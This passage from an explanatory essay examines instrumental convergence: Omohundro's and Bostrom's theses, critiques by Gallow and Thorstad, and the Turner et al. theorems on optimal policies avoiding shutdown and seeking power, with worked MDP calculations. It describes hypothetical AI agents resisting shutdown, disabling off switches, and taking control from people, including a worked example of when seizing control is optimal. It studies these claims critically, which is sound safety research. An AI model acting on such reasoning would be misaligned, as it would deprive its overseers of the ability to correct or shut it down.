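# Instrumental convergence under reward functions drawn from natural distributions

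## What the question asks and how it is made precise

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final one. An AI system built to prove theorems and one built to make paperclips have no final goal in common, but both need to keep running, and both can use more energy and hardware. Researchers who worry about advanced AI take the hypothesis seriously because, if it is true, they could predict part of a system's behaviour, including resistance to shutdown, without knowing the system's goals.

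The usual examples of instrumental convergence use goals that somebody picked by hand to make the point. A paperclip maker resists shutdown, but that doesn't show how typical its goal is. The question is whether the same behaviour appears when the goal comes from a family that nobody assembled with the answer in mind, and this depends a good deal on the family.

### The thesis in Omohundro and Bostrom

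In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to model and improve themselves, express their goals as a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) and protect that function from modification. They would also tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

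The running example is a chess robot, which Omohundro (2009) used in *AGI-08 Talk* to show that even a harmless-looking goal can lead to trouble. A switched-off robot wins no more games, so its utility function gives a very low score to any action that allows it to be switched off. The robot also has reason to acquire resources, since it can use computing power for its search and money for chess books and tutors (Omohundro 2013, *Rational agents have universal drives*). Its goal doesn't mention survival or money, and it puts no negative weight on theft or murder.

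Later authors quote the formulation of instrumental convergence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition.

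Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to survive if its goal extends some way into the future, because it can usually do something for the goal if it is still around. The surviving agent need not be the same machine, as long as it has the same goal. A program that can copy itself may care little about any one copy, which is why Bostrom ranks preserving the goal above preserving the body. The agent also has a reason to acquire resources, because mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose. This holds even for goals that look easy to satisfy. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it really has 32, for as long as it has nothing better to do with them.

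Bostrom also states limits. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it, and an agent that arrives after its competitors have taken everything may have nothing left to acquire.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Bostrom's formulation infers what an agent would do from what would help it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow's ends, but Gallow is not going to try to become one, because the wealth is worth less to Gallow than the time it would take, and the attempt might fail anyway. Whether a pursuit is rational depends on what it requires, its risks and what else the agent could be doing. Gallow also considers an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. More resources would not help it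 if it had to stop to collect them. This is an ordinary goal that was not specially designed to make acquiring resources a bad idea, but the time pressure is enough to make it one.

Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources with little sacrifice. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so the reply already assumes something about its goals. This seems right, but Bostrom's version of the reply needs only a weak assumption. Launching one self-replicating space probe uses a little matter and energy and returns an enormous amount of both. That trade would look bad only to an agent that cared about something else, such as speed.

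David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, another philosopher, adds a question of degree. Most people pursue money, few would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to take over the world. Thorstad therefore distinguishes three claims:

- A subgoal such as survival or resources would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue it, given its costs and the alternatives.
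- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Arguments for existential risk need the last of these claims, and Thorstad complains that defenders of these arguments mostly supply evidence for the other two. Sampling reward functions, or proving theorems about them, bears mainly on the middle claim. It can show what an agent would do in a given environment, with the downsides and alternatives included. It can tell us about catastrophe only if the environment contains people and some way of harming them, and most of the models do not include both.

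In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin also challenges the claim about usefulness, arguing that nobody can assess it without an account of what it means to promote a goal. In the formal models, an action promotes a goal, by stipulation, to the extent that it raises the agent's expected reward or utility.

### A fork in the road

Much of the formal work uses a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly reward loses weight with delay, so an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects a total of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes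 the expected total. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which built the first formal theory of these tendencies in MDPs, treats optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents.

A very small MDP already shows the effect. From a starting state the agent has k + 1 actions. One leads to shutdown, a terminal state, which means that every action available there leaves the agent where it is. Each of the others leads to a room in which the agent then stays for good. Going to a state x and staying there is worth

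R(start) + γ/(1 − γ) · R(x).

Only R(x) differs between the options, so the optimal action leads to the state with the highest reward. If each of the k + 1 end states gets its reward independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore optimal with probability 1/(k + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. That is one in ten with nine rooms and one in a thousand with 999.

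Nor does the discount rate, in this version, because every option is one step away. It starts to matter if the rooms lie behind a corridor. Suppose the agent chooses between shutdown and the corridor, and from the corridor must pick a room on the next step. Shutdown is then optimal when

R(shutdown) > (1 − γ) · R(corridor) + γ · (the best room's reward).

If all rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the average reward of the corridor is 1/2 and the average of the best of k rooms is k/(k + 1). The probability that shutdown is optimal works out at

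(1 − γ)/2 + γ/(k + 1).

With nine rooms, the probability that shutdown is optimal is close to 0.5 for a very short-sighted agent, 0.30 at γ = 0.5, 0.14 at γ = 0.9, and close to 0.10 for a far-sighted agent. It falls because a short-sighted agent compares shutdown only with the corridor, while a far-sighted agent compares it with all the rooms beyond.

The two versions also differ in what counts as a bias. Gallow calls an act convergent, in a weak sense, if an agent with random desires would choose it from a menu of n acts with probability above 1/n. By that standard, the fork without a corridor shows no bias, because shutdown is one of k + 1 acts and the agent chooses it with probability 1/(k + 1), the same as any single room. A bias appears only if the rooms are grouped together as "staying on". With the corridor, staying on is one of two acts, and a far-sighted agent chooses it with probability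 near k/(k + 1). So the claim that random agents avoid shutdown depends partly on how the designer of the example arranges the menu.

### What the fork assumes about shutdown

The value 1/(k + 1) depends on the assumption that shutdown's reward is drawn from the same distribution as every other state's. Many goals people discuss don't fit this assumption. For example, the chess robot plays no more games after shutdown, so shutdown gets the lowest possible reward.

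Small changes to the assumed rewards greatly change how likely shutdown is to be optimal. If shutdown has a fixed reward of 0 and the rooms' rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal with probability zero. If the rooms' rewards range from −1 to 0 instead, shutdown is always optimal. If they range from −1 to 1, shutdown is optimal only when all k rooms have negative rewards, which has probability 1 in 2ᵏ, or 1 in 512 for nine rooms. None of these assumptions is obviously the right one.

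Thorstad challenges the same premise in a different way, by replacing an environment's shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. The reasoning that favoured the rooms now favours Dreamland, because Dreamland contains more states. In the fork, splitting shutdown into m separate states with independent rewards raises its probability to m/(m + k), so with 81 dream states and nine rooms, Dreamland's probability would be 0.9.

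Thorstad offers defenders of the argument two replies. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case the danger is easy to fix. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would recognize that the dream states are all alike and value them equally, in which case counting states was not a good guide. The second reply is more plausible, but it weakens the argument, because the number of states then matters only where the states differ in ways that affect the agent's reward. The same restriction applies to the rooms. If the agent's goal gives all nine rooms the same reward, the agent is again equally likely to take either branch of the fork.

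### Why "most" needs a distribution

The claim that most reward functions favour staying on in the fork has no meaning until someone specifies a probability distribution over reward functions, or some other way of counting them. Infinitely many reward functions favour shutdown and infinitely many favour a room. Gallow proves the same for any two acts with different expected consequences in a one-off decision.

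The choice of distribution can determine the answer by itself. Turner and colleagues give the example of a distribution that puts all its probability on one reward function, which gives a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. Heading for that state is then certain to be optimal, so what optimal policies "tend" to do seems to depend on one's prior beliefs. To address this, they count the ways of reassigning a reward function's values among the states. They acknowledge that this is also a choice, since it gives every reassignment equal weight when designers may in practice be more likely to specify some than others.

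Some families of reward functions are chosen only to force an answer. Rewarding an agent only for shutting down makes shutdown optimal, and rewarding it for each step in operation makes survival optimal by turning survival into a final goal. Gallow constructs a case against goal preservation in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible, but pressing either button makes it want only to press the other one as often as possible. It cannot press the left button even once and keep its goal, so it serves that goal best by giving it up. Such cases show that exceptions exist, which was not in dispute. As Sharadin notes, Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, so one goal that breaks the pattern doesn't refute it. One goal that fits the pattern doesn't confirm the thesis either, for the same reason.

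Call a distribution over reward functions *natural*, then, if nobody chose it to produce or prevent the behaviour in question. This rules out the rigged cases and leaves a lot open. The literature has no settled definition of a natural distribution. Gallow claims to know "a very natural way" of spreading probability over an agent's desires, but no natural way of doing so over the decisions it might face. Five families come up repeatedly:

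- **Independent rewards.** Each state's reward comes separately from one common distribution, as in the fork.
- **Permutation-symmetric rewards.** Swapping rewards among states or outcomes leaves the distribution unchanged, though the rewards may be correlated.
- **Simplicity-weighted rewards.** Reward functions with shorter descriptions get more of the probability.
- **Feature-based rewards.** The reward depends on a few features of the world, such as games won or paperclips made, so states that share those features share a reward.
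- **Goals left by training.** The distribution covers whatever goals a training process tends to produce, whether or not its designers intended them.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues for symmetry on the grounds that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to expect it to favour one outcome over another, and so should treat every reassignment of utilities among outcomes as equally likely. The result for the fork doesn't require the stronger assumption of independence, because any symmetric distribution without ties gives the same 1/(k + 1).

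But people who build AI systems are not that ignorant. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Bostrom remarks that an AI that counts grains of sand or calculates digits of pi would be easier to create than one with human-like values, which is a reason to put extra weight on simple goals. Omohundro's chess robot has a feature-based goal, as do most of the examples in the informal literature. Even the right reward function may not describe the resulting agent, because trained agents need not be even approximately optimal for the reward that trained them, as Turner and Tadepalli (2022) stress.

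Thorstad thinks this gap between possible goals and likely goals undermines the counting arguments. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make the person a robber. If we add blackmail and murder as options, each with its own large negative value, most ways of reassigning the values favour some crime. But the person is no more likely to commit one, because the number of available crimes did not affect how they acquired their values. This is a good objection to treating a count of reward functions as a forecast. It applies to AI systems only if training shapes their goals about as reliably as upbringing shapes a person's, which is an empirical question.

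## Counting theorems for symmetric families of reward functions

The counts that Thorstad objects to come from theorems by Turner and colleagues. Any reward function's numbers can be reassigned among the states in many ways. In environments with the right structure, at least half of all these reassignments make it optimal to keep options open, and at least half make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced "at least half" with a larger fraction for environments where survival gives access to many more outcomes than shutdown.

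### Options as visit distributions

Turner and colleagues illustrate the theorems with an environment of eight states. From the start, the agent can go up into shutdown, where it stays permanently, or go left or right through a hall into a room with two states. In the left room, the agent can stay in state P indefinitely, but from state Q it has to go back to P on its next move. In the right room, it can stay in either state, Y or Z, or move between them. It can never go back from a room to the start.

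To compare these options without mentioning any reward, we can record how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. This record is the policy's visit distribution. For a state x, it is

f(x) = the sum over steps t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ · (the probability that the agent is in x at step t).

The value of the policy is the sum of f(x) · R(x) over all states. The visit distribution f depends only on the environment and the policy, and the reward function R specifies the goal. So the set of visit distributions available from a state works as a list of the agent's options there.

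Shutting down gives the agent one option, which puts a weight of 1/(1 − γ) on the shutdown state. From P, the agent has two options: stay in P, or alternate between P and Q. From Y, it has three: stay in Y, alternate between Y and Z, or cross to Z and stay there.

Some options are dominated, meaning they can never be strictly best, and the theorems can ignore them. Alternating between Y and Z is dominated because the agent does better to go to whichever has the higher reward and stay there. Alternating between P and Q is not dominated, because it is the only way to keep visiting Q. An agent in the left room that values Q above P would therefore alternate.

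### POWER

Optimality probability, the chance that an action is optimal when the reward function comes from a given distribution, measures how often an action wins. Turner and colleagues also wanted a measure of how much a state enables an agent to do. Some philosophers understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and the formal version averages over reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

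Here V*(s, γ) is the highest expected total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The factor in front turns the discounted total into something like a reward per step, which stops the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

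Suppose every state's reward is independent and uniform between 0 and 1. At shutdown, the agent collects R(shutdown) forever, so V* − R is γ/(1 − γ) · R(shutdown). Multiplying by the factor (1 − γ)/γ in the definition of POWER leaves R(shutdown), which averages 1/2. At Y, the agent can spend all its remaining time in whichever of Y and Z has the higher reward. The same multiplication leaves the larger of two independent uniform draws, which averages 2/3. So POWER is 1/2 at shutdown and 2/3 at Y, for every discount rate.

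P falls in between. The agent can reach Q on the next step but can spend only every other step there, and POWER comes to

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

This is close to 2/3 for an agent that cares only about the next step. It falls to 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and to 7/12 (about 0.58) as γ approaches 1.

These values depend on the distribution. If every reward function in the distribution gave 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, shutdown would have the highest possible POWER. Shutdown and Y therefore need to be compared across a range of distributions, and the orbits below provide a way to do this.

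A far-sighted agent's POWER changes little when it makes a move it can undo. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The large differences come from choices that make some states unreachable, such as entering one of the rooms or shutting down.

The definition also credits the agent with anything an optimal policy could do. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person has the power to win the lottery. In their example, a state has an astronomical number of actions. One action leads to one end state, another leads to a second, and all the others lead to a third. With uniform rewards and an agent that cares about the long run, this state has a POWER of 3/4. An agent that cannot find the first two actions can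 expect only 1/2 there. It would be better off in a state that leads to two easily found end states, where it can expect 2/3. They suggest replacing the optimal policy in the formula with the best policy that the agent knows about.

Optimal agents do not necessarily tend to head for states with high POWER. In one environment from the same paper, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet north is optimal with probability only 1/3. This can happen because POWER averages how well the agent does across reward functions, while optimality probability measures how often an action is optimal. A detour through a state with high POWER can therefore be optimal less often than the alternative. Claims about seeking POWER and claims about what is optimal need separate proofs, and the theorems below cover both.

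### What "most" means

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that result from permuting its values among the states. For the eight states, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members if all the rewards are different, and fewer if some are equal.

Thorstad uses an agent that values shutdown at 3, P and Q at 2 each, Y and Z at 1 each, and the start and the two halls at 0. This agent shuts itself down. Its orbit has 1,680 members. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown is strictly best for 321 members of the orbit, tied for best for 149, and worse than another option for the remaining 1,210.

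Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of count. One quantity is greater than or equal to another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make it strictly greater as make it strictly smaller. They compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit. Because the condition covers every orbit, it must hold whatever reward values are chosen.

This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" in one respect, because an even split is enough. A reward function that gives every state the same value satisfies it trivially, since every option ties. The theorems also give a strict result when the larger set has a non-dominated option with no counterpart in the smaller set. The claim then fails in the opposite direction, so in at least one orbit more reward functions favor the larger set than the smaller one.

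The definition also covers distributions over reward functions, which connects the count to probability. Reassigning rewards among states can turn one distribution into another, so a distribution has an orbit too. If the distribution is permutation-symmetric, as it is when rewards are independent and identically distributed, reassignment leaves it unchanged and its orbit has only one member. The theorems' count over the orbit then reduces to a single inequality, which states that one action is at least as likely to be optimal as another.

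For a distribution that isn't symmetric, such as one in which reward depends on the number of paperclips, the theorems show only that the claim holds for at least half of the distribution's relabelled versions. They don't establish whether the distribution we care about is one of them.

### The swap

For the main proof, let A and B be two sets of options, and suppose that B contains a relabelled copy of A. That is, we can pair off some of the states and swap the labels within each pair so that every visit distribution in A becomes one in B. Call this swap φ. For a reward function R, let φR be R with the rewards swapped within each pair.

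If we swap the same state labels in a visit distribution and in the reward function, the value stays the same, because the agent still spends the same amount of time collecting each reward.

Now write best(A, R) for the value of the best option in A under the reward function R, and suppose that R favours A, so that best(A, R) > best(B, R). Then

best(B, φR) ≥ best(A, R) > best(B, R) ≥ best(A, φR).

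The left inequality holds because B contains the copy of A, which is worth as much under φR as A is under R. The right inequality holds because B contains the copy, which is worth as much under R as A is under φR. So φR favours B over A.

Applying the swap twice restores the original reward function, so the swap can't turn two different reward functions into the same one. Every member of the orbit that favours A therefore has its own partner that favours B, so those that favour A can't be in the majority.

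In the eight-state environment, let A be the options that begin by going left and B the options that begin by going right. The swap exchanges the two halls with each other, P with Y, and Q with Z. The agent can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, and it can also stay in Z. If the reward is 1 in P and Q and 0 elsewhere, the agent goes left. After the swap, the reward is 1 in Y and Z instead, and the agent goes right. Because each left option matches a right option at every step, going right is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate, and it also tends to lead to more POWER.

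If the agent has options outside both A and B, as it does here with shutdown, the swap must also leave the value of those options unchanged. Otherwise one of them could become more valuable than B after the swap. The condition holds here because shutdown isn't in any of the pairs.

Turner and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Immediately breaking the vase leaves the robot with strictly fewer options, so optimal policies tend to avoid it.

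### Why shutdown needs a separate theorem

Matching options step for step is a strict requirement, and shutdown doesn't meet it in the eight-state environment. The agent reaches shutdown in one step. It needs two steps to reach a state in either room where it can stay, and it collects the hall's reward on the way, so neither room contains an exact copy of "shut down now".

Thorstad reads the theorem as ranking left above shutdown at every discount rate, but it doesn't support so broad a claim. For example, suppose that one state is worth 0 and every other state is worth 1, which gives an orbit of eight reward functions. For any γ below 1, shutdown beats going left for two of them, those with the 0 in the left hall or in P, while going left beats shutdown for only one, the one with the 0 at shutdown itself.

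The result about shutdown therefore uses average reward, which depends only on the share of its time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call these shares a recurrent state distribution. States that the agent passes through only briefly, such as the halls, no longer count. From the start of the eight-state environment, the agent can end up spending all its time in just one of shutdown, P, Y or Z. It can also split its time equally between P and Q, or between Y and Z, though the split between Y and Z is dominated.

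The theorem then has the same form as before. If one set of long-run distributions contains a relabelled copy of another, and the remaining non-dominated distributions visit none of the states involved, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller one to contain the optimum for most reward functions.

A corollary applies this to any single state in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent could instead settle in some other state, then for most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than the given state is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in it. The condition about the remaining distributions is easy to meet because "everywhere else" already includes all of them.

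The corollary concerns where agents end up, and an agent can pass through a state without staying there. A robot may well cross the middle of a room even if idling there forever would be suboptimal. But shutdown is terminal, so an agent that enters it can't end up anywhere else. An agent whose optimum lies elsewhere must therefore avoid shutdown altogether, which is how a result about long-run behaviour becomes one about shutdown avoidance.

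Turner and colleagues illustrate the corollary with the video game Pac-Man, keeping its rules but not its score. A ghost is about to catch the player from the left, so going left leads to a "game over" screen, while going in other directions leads to thousands of other long-run outcomes. Not going left is therefore optimal for most reward functions, although most of these look nothing like the game's real score.

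The "game over" screen shows the final position of everything in the maze, so each way of dying is a separate state with its own reward. Many of the outcomes that survival makes available may be later deaths, such as being caught by a different ghost. Turner and Tadepalli therefore describe the result as the player avoiding immediate death to reach a future terminal state.

### How often shutdown is optimal in the eight-state environment

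With uniform independent rewards, we can calculate the probability directly. Let x be the reward at shutdown. For an agent that maximizes average reward, shutdown is optimal when Y, Z and P are each worth at most x and the average of P and Q is at most x.

The conditions on Y and Z hold together with probability x². The conditions on P and on the average of P and Q hold together with probability

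- 3x²/2 if x is at most 1/2,
- 2x − 1/2 − x²/2 if x is above 1/2.

Multiplying by x² and integrating from 0 to 1 gives 3/320 from the lower half of the range and 217/960 from the upper half. The total is 113/480, or about 23.5%.

If the left room had only the state P, shutdown would be one of four equally likely optimal outcomes, with probability 25%. But the agent can also alternate between P and Q, which is sometimes optimal, so the probability for shutdown falls to 23.5%. Y and Z are each as likely to be optimal as shutdown, so going right is optimal with probability 47.1%, and going left with the remaining 29.4%. An agent that cares only about the next step would choose each of the three directions with probability 1/3, because it would compare only shutdown and the two halls.

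So the tendency in this environment is real but modest. Nearly a quarter of these agents shut themselves down.

### How the bound grows with the number of copies

The original theorem guarantees only that the reward functions favouring shutdown aren't in the majority. Turner and colleagues suspected that more available swaps would give a stronger guarantee, and Turner and Tadepalli proved this.

Their example is a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes: the ghost, a cherry and an apple. Suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0. Two of the six ways of assigning them make the ghost the best outcome, and each of these is matched with two assignments that make a fruit the best outcome. The table gives utilities in the order ghost, cherry, apple.

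| Ghost is best | After swapping ghost and cherry | After swapping ghost and apple |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 5, 10 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0, 10, 5 | 5, 0, 10 |

The six entries are all different, so twice as many assignments favour surviving as favour dying.

In general, B contains n copies of A if there are n swaps that each move A onto a separate part of B and leave the other copies in place. Every reward function that favours A then has n partners that favour B. To get a bound n times stronger, we also need to show that we count no partner twice.

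After we apply the swap belonging to one copy, that copy holds an option worth as much as the best of A was before, while the other copies keep their old, lower values. So we can tell from the new reward function which swap produced it, and undoing that swap recovers the original. No two partners therefore coincide, and every orbit has at least n times as many members that favour B as members that favour A. So B is at least as good as A for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit.

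In the eight-state environment, the agent can stay in shutdown or in any of three other states, P, Y and Z, so n = 3. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit. This bound is consistent with the direct calculation, in which avoiding shutdown is optimal for 76.5% of reward functions with independent, uniformly distributed rewards. It also holds for the orbit of Thorstad's shutdown-seeking agent, where avoiding shutdown is at least as good for 1,359 of the 1,680 members, or 81%.

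These fractions count ties as cases where avoiding shutdown is optimal, which can matter a lot when a reward function is zero almost everywhere. Suppose one state has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. Of the eight reward functions in the orbit, one favours shutdown, four favour going into a room, and three reward only the start or a hall, which makes no difference in the long run. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for seven of the eight but strictly better for only four. In the other three, the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties.

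The bound grows with the number of alternatives. If the outcomes of going right divide into 500 copies of the outcomes of going left, then at least 500 times as many reward functions in each orbit favour going right as favour going left. Turner and Tadepalli remark that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. The bound would guarantee this if there were 999,999 other states to end up in, which is plausible for a game with so many possible positions.

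Because the proof requires whole copies, two outcomes on one side and three on the other give only one copy, which guarantees half of each orbit. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the guarantee should reflect the ratio of 3 to 2, which would raise it to three-fifths. Three-fifths is already correct for independent continuous rewards, because each of the five outcomes is equally likely to be the best.

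These results depend on which outcomes count as different. The one-in-a-million figure comes from the number of screens the game can display, and a goal that doesn't distinguish between most of those screens isn't a typical member of a symmetric family. The bound can equally favour harmless states, and Thorstad's Dreamland example uses it to conclude that agents will count sheep.

### When an environment has the required structure

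A theorem about copies is useful only if real environments contain them. Turner and colleagues argue that many do, because environments tend to be regular. For example, if a robot can move around three similar rooms, its position consists of a room number and a place within the room. The long-run outcomes divide into three matching groups, one for each room, and swapping room numbers turns one group into another. A choice between two irreversible actions that lead to separate sets of outcomes also satisfies the theorem's conditions if one set contains a copy of the other.

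Randomness can prevent the two sets of options from matching. If an action in one set succeeds 90% of the time and no action in the other has those odds, relabelling states won't turn one set into the other. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work. The corollary about shutdown is more robust because it requires only that the agent can reach with certainty both shutdown and another state where it can stay.

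The proofs also cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Real tasks are usually only partly observable, and trained policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting argument to many other ways of making decisions, which matters for trained agents. The swap only requires a decision rule under which exchanging the rewards exchanges the choices.

### A fraction of an orbit is not a forecast

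A property that holds for three-quarters of an orbit has a three-quarters chance of holding only if every reassignment is equally likely, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be the case. They argue that, under the conditions of the theorems, someone with no other information should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power. But designers don't choose reward functions arbitrarily.

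They answer that even a careful designer may struggle to find a member of the orbit that gives the agent no harmful incentive to seek power. No theorem supports this claim, and it isn't obviously true or false. In the eight-state environment, a designer can easily write a reward function that favours shutdown by giving shutdown the highest reward. People worry about the difficulty of writing one that makes the agent useful and also leaves it willing to shut down. The count doesn't measure that difficulty, because it treats useful and useless reward functions alike.

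*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the relevance of the theorems but limits the result to most reward functions under symmetry assumptions. It leaves open whether frontier AI systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. This seems like the right reading. The theorems make it hard to maintain that shutdown avoidance could arise only if somebody built a survival instinct into the agent, since it appears in agents with arbitrary rewards, but they don't give the probability that a particular system will resist shutdown.

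### From keeping options open to taking resources

People who worry about advanced AI are usually more concerned that agents will take resources and control from people than that agents will prefer to stay on. Turner and colleagues have no theorem about the first concern. They conjecture, "extrapolating" from their results, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

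Thorstad thinks this gap undermines the use of the theorems in arguments for existential risk. Those arguments need a reason to expect that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. Shutdown avoidance naturally comes in later, as a reply to people who say we could just switch such a system off. It helps explain why an attempt to disempower humanity might succeed, but it gives no reason to expect one.

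Thorstad considers two ways of closing the gap. One is to argue that an agent that wants to preserve its options will take as many resources as it can, both to have more options and to stop people from taking options away. But an agent can want to preserve some options without wanting to maximize them by any means. Thorstad also cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could itself reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

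The other way is to argue that agents that seek POWER are power-seeking in the worrying sense. Thorstad replies that POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to achieve goals, and an agent could want to be well placed to help humanity or save the whales. This is right, although it makes POWER sound slightly more benign than it is. POWER is averaged over a distribution of goals, so an agent in a high-POWER state is well placed to do many things it doesn't currently want to do. That would matter if its goals changed or somebody else gained control of it, but it doesn't give the agent a motive to do those things.

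Defenders of the theorems can respond that Turner and colleagues label the claim about resources as a conjecture, so the complaint applies to people who cite the theorems as proof of it. They can add that shutdown avoidance is also a serious problem if people rely on an off switch to correct mistakes. An agent that disables the switch takes one kind of control away from its operators, whatever its goal, though this is far short of disempowering humanity.

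The most direct response is to add people and resources to the environment and apply the theorem again. Suppose an agent that maximizes average reward can either leave people in charge, which gives it a choice of ten lasting outcomes, or take control, which gives it a choice of a thousand others. The thousand outcomes contain a hundred copies of the ten, so the theorem does apply to disempowerment in this environment, and taking control is optimal for at least 100/101 (about 99%) of the reward functions in every orbit.

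But the example assumes that taking control always works and carries no penalty. Suppose instead that the attempt has a one-in-ten chance of failing, and that failure leads to shutdown. The theorem no longer applies, because taking control is now a gamble and relabelling can't turn a certain outcome into one. With uniform independent rewards, taking control is optimal about 62% of the time. If the attempt fails half the time, the figure drops to about 18%, even though success still offers a hundred times as many outcomes.

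An agent with ten outcomes to choose from can usually find one that it likes nearly as much as the best of a thousand, so it would gain little by taking control and could lose a good deal. A defender of the conjecture about resources therefore has to argue that capable agents could take control with little risk, or that they would find the outcomes available under human control much worse than ten drawn at random. Either might be true of a particular system, but we can't establish that by counting outcomes.

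## Decision theory with randomly drawn utilities

The counting theorems don't apply when an action is a gamble, and any real attempt to gain power is a gamble. Expected utility theory handles gambles by weighting the utility of each possible outcome by its probability. Gallow and Tarsney both use it to work out what an agent would choose if its utility function were drawn at random, with no discount rate or step-by-step reward.

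Gallow finds the instrumental convergence thesis mostly false, while Tarsney finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. These conclusions differ mostly because Gallow and Tarsney treat different things as outcomes and resources, and their theorems don't conflict.

### Desires over whole worlds

In Gallow's model, an agent has desires about whole worlds. Gallow explained in a comment on the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* that a world covers all of history and every region of space. An agent can therefore have preferences about worlds in which it dies early or never exists.

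A function D assigns a number D(W) to each of finitely many worlds, and an act A gives each world a probability P(W). The expected utility of A is the sum of P(W) · D(W) over all worlds. Gallow samples D under three conditions:

- Every world has the same expected value, μ.
- Each world's value is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- The values of different worlds are independent, so learning how much the agent values some worlds tells us nothing about the others.

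These conditions describe a version of independent rewards, with the extra requirement of symmetry around the mean.

It also matters whether two acts can lead to the same world. Gallow calls a decision "small world" if they can, and "grand world" if they can't because the description of each world includes which act the agent chose. Suppose that for every world there is an act that is certain to bring it about, and that one further act might bring about any of them. In the small-world version, the uncertain act can never be strictly best, since the agent could choose the act that is certain to bring about its favourite world. In the grand-world version, the uncertain act can be strictly best, because the agent might like not knowing what the future holds.

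Gallow thinks arguments about catastrophe need the grand-world version. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms, and a model should allow for that preference.

### What random desires favour in a single choice

The first result is that, given any two acts whose consequences differ, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Each desire function has a mirror image, which replaces every D(W) with 2μ − D(W), and the three conditions make the function and its mirror image equally likely. Mirroring reverses the sign of the difference in expected utility between the two acts, because each act's probabilities add up to 1. So every function that favours one act has an equally likely mirror image that favours the other.

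An act beats any given alternative with probability 1/2, even when one of the two keeps the agent alive and the other kills it. To be the best act on a menu, an act has to beat every alternative, so in a one-off decision no act is more likely than not to be strictly best.

The result depends on the symmetry around μ. Suppose utilities follow an exponential distribution, in which most outcomes are poor and a few are very good. An agent choosing between a certain outcome and a fair coin flip between two others prefers the coin flip with probability 5/9, because the flip has two chances to include a very good outcome.

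With three or more acts, the odds can differ even under Gallow's conditions. If the values of worlds are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act is also normally distributed, with standard deviation

σ · √(the sum of P(W)² over all worlds).

The square root is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for an act with two equally likely results, and 0.5 for one with four. The expected utility of an act that leaves more to chance is an average over more worlds, so it tends to be closer to μ. An act that leaves less to chance is more likely to have an expected utility far from μ, and so is more likely to be either the best or the worst act.

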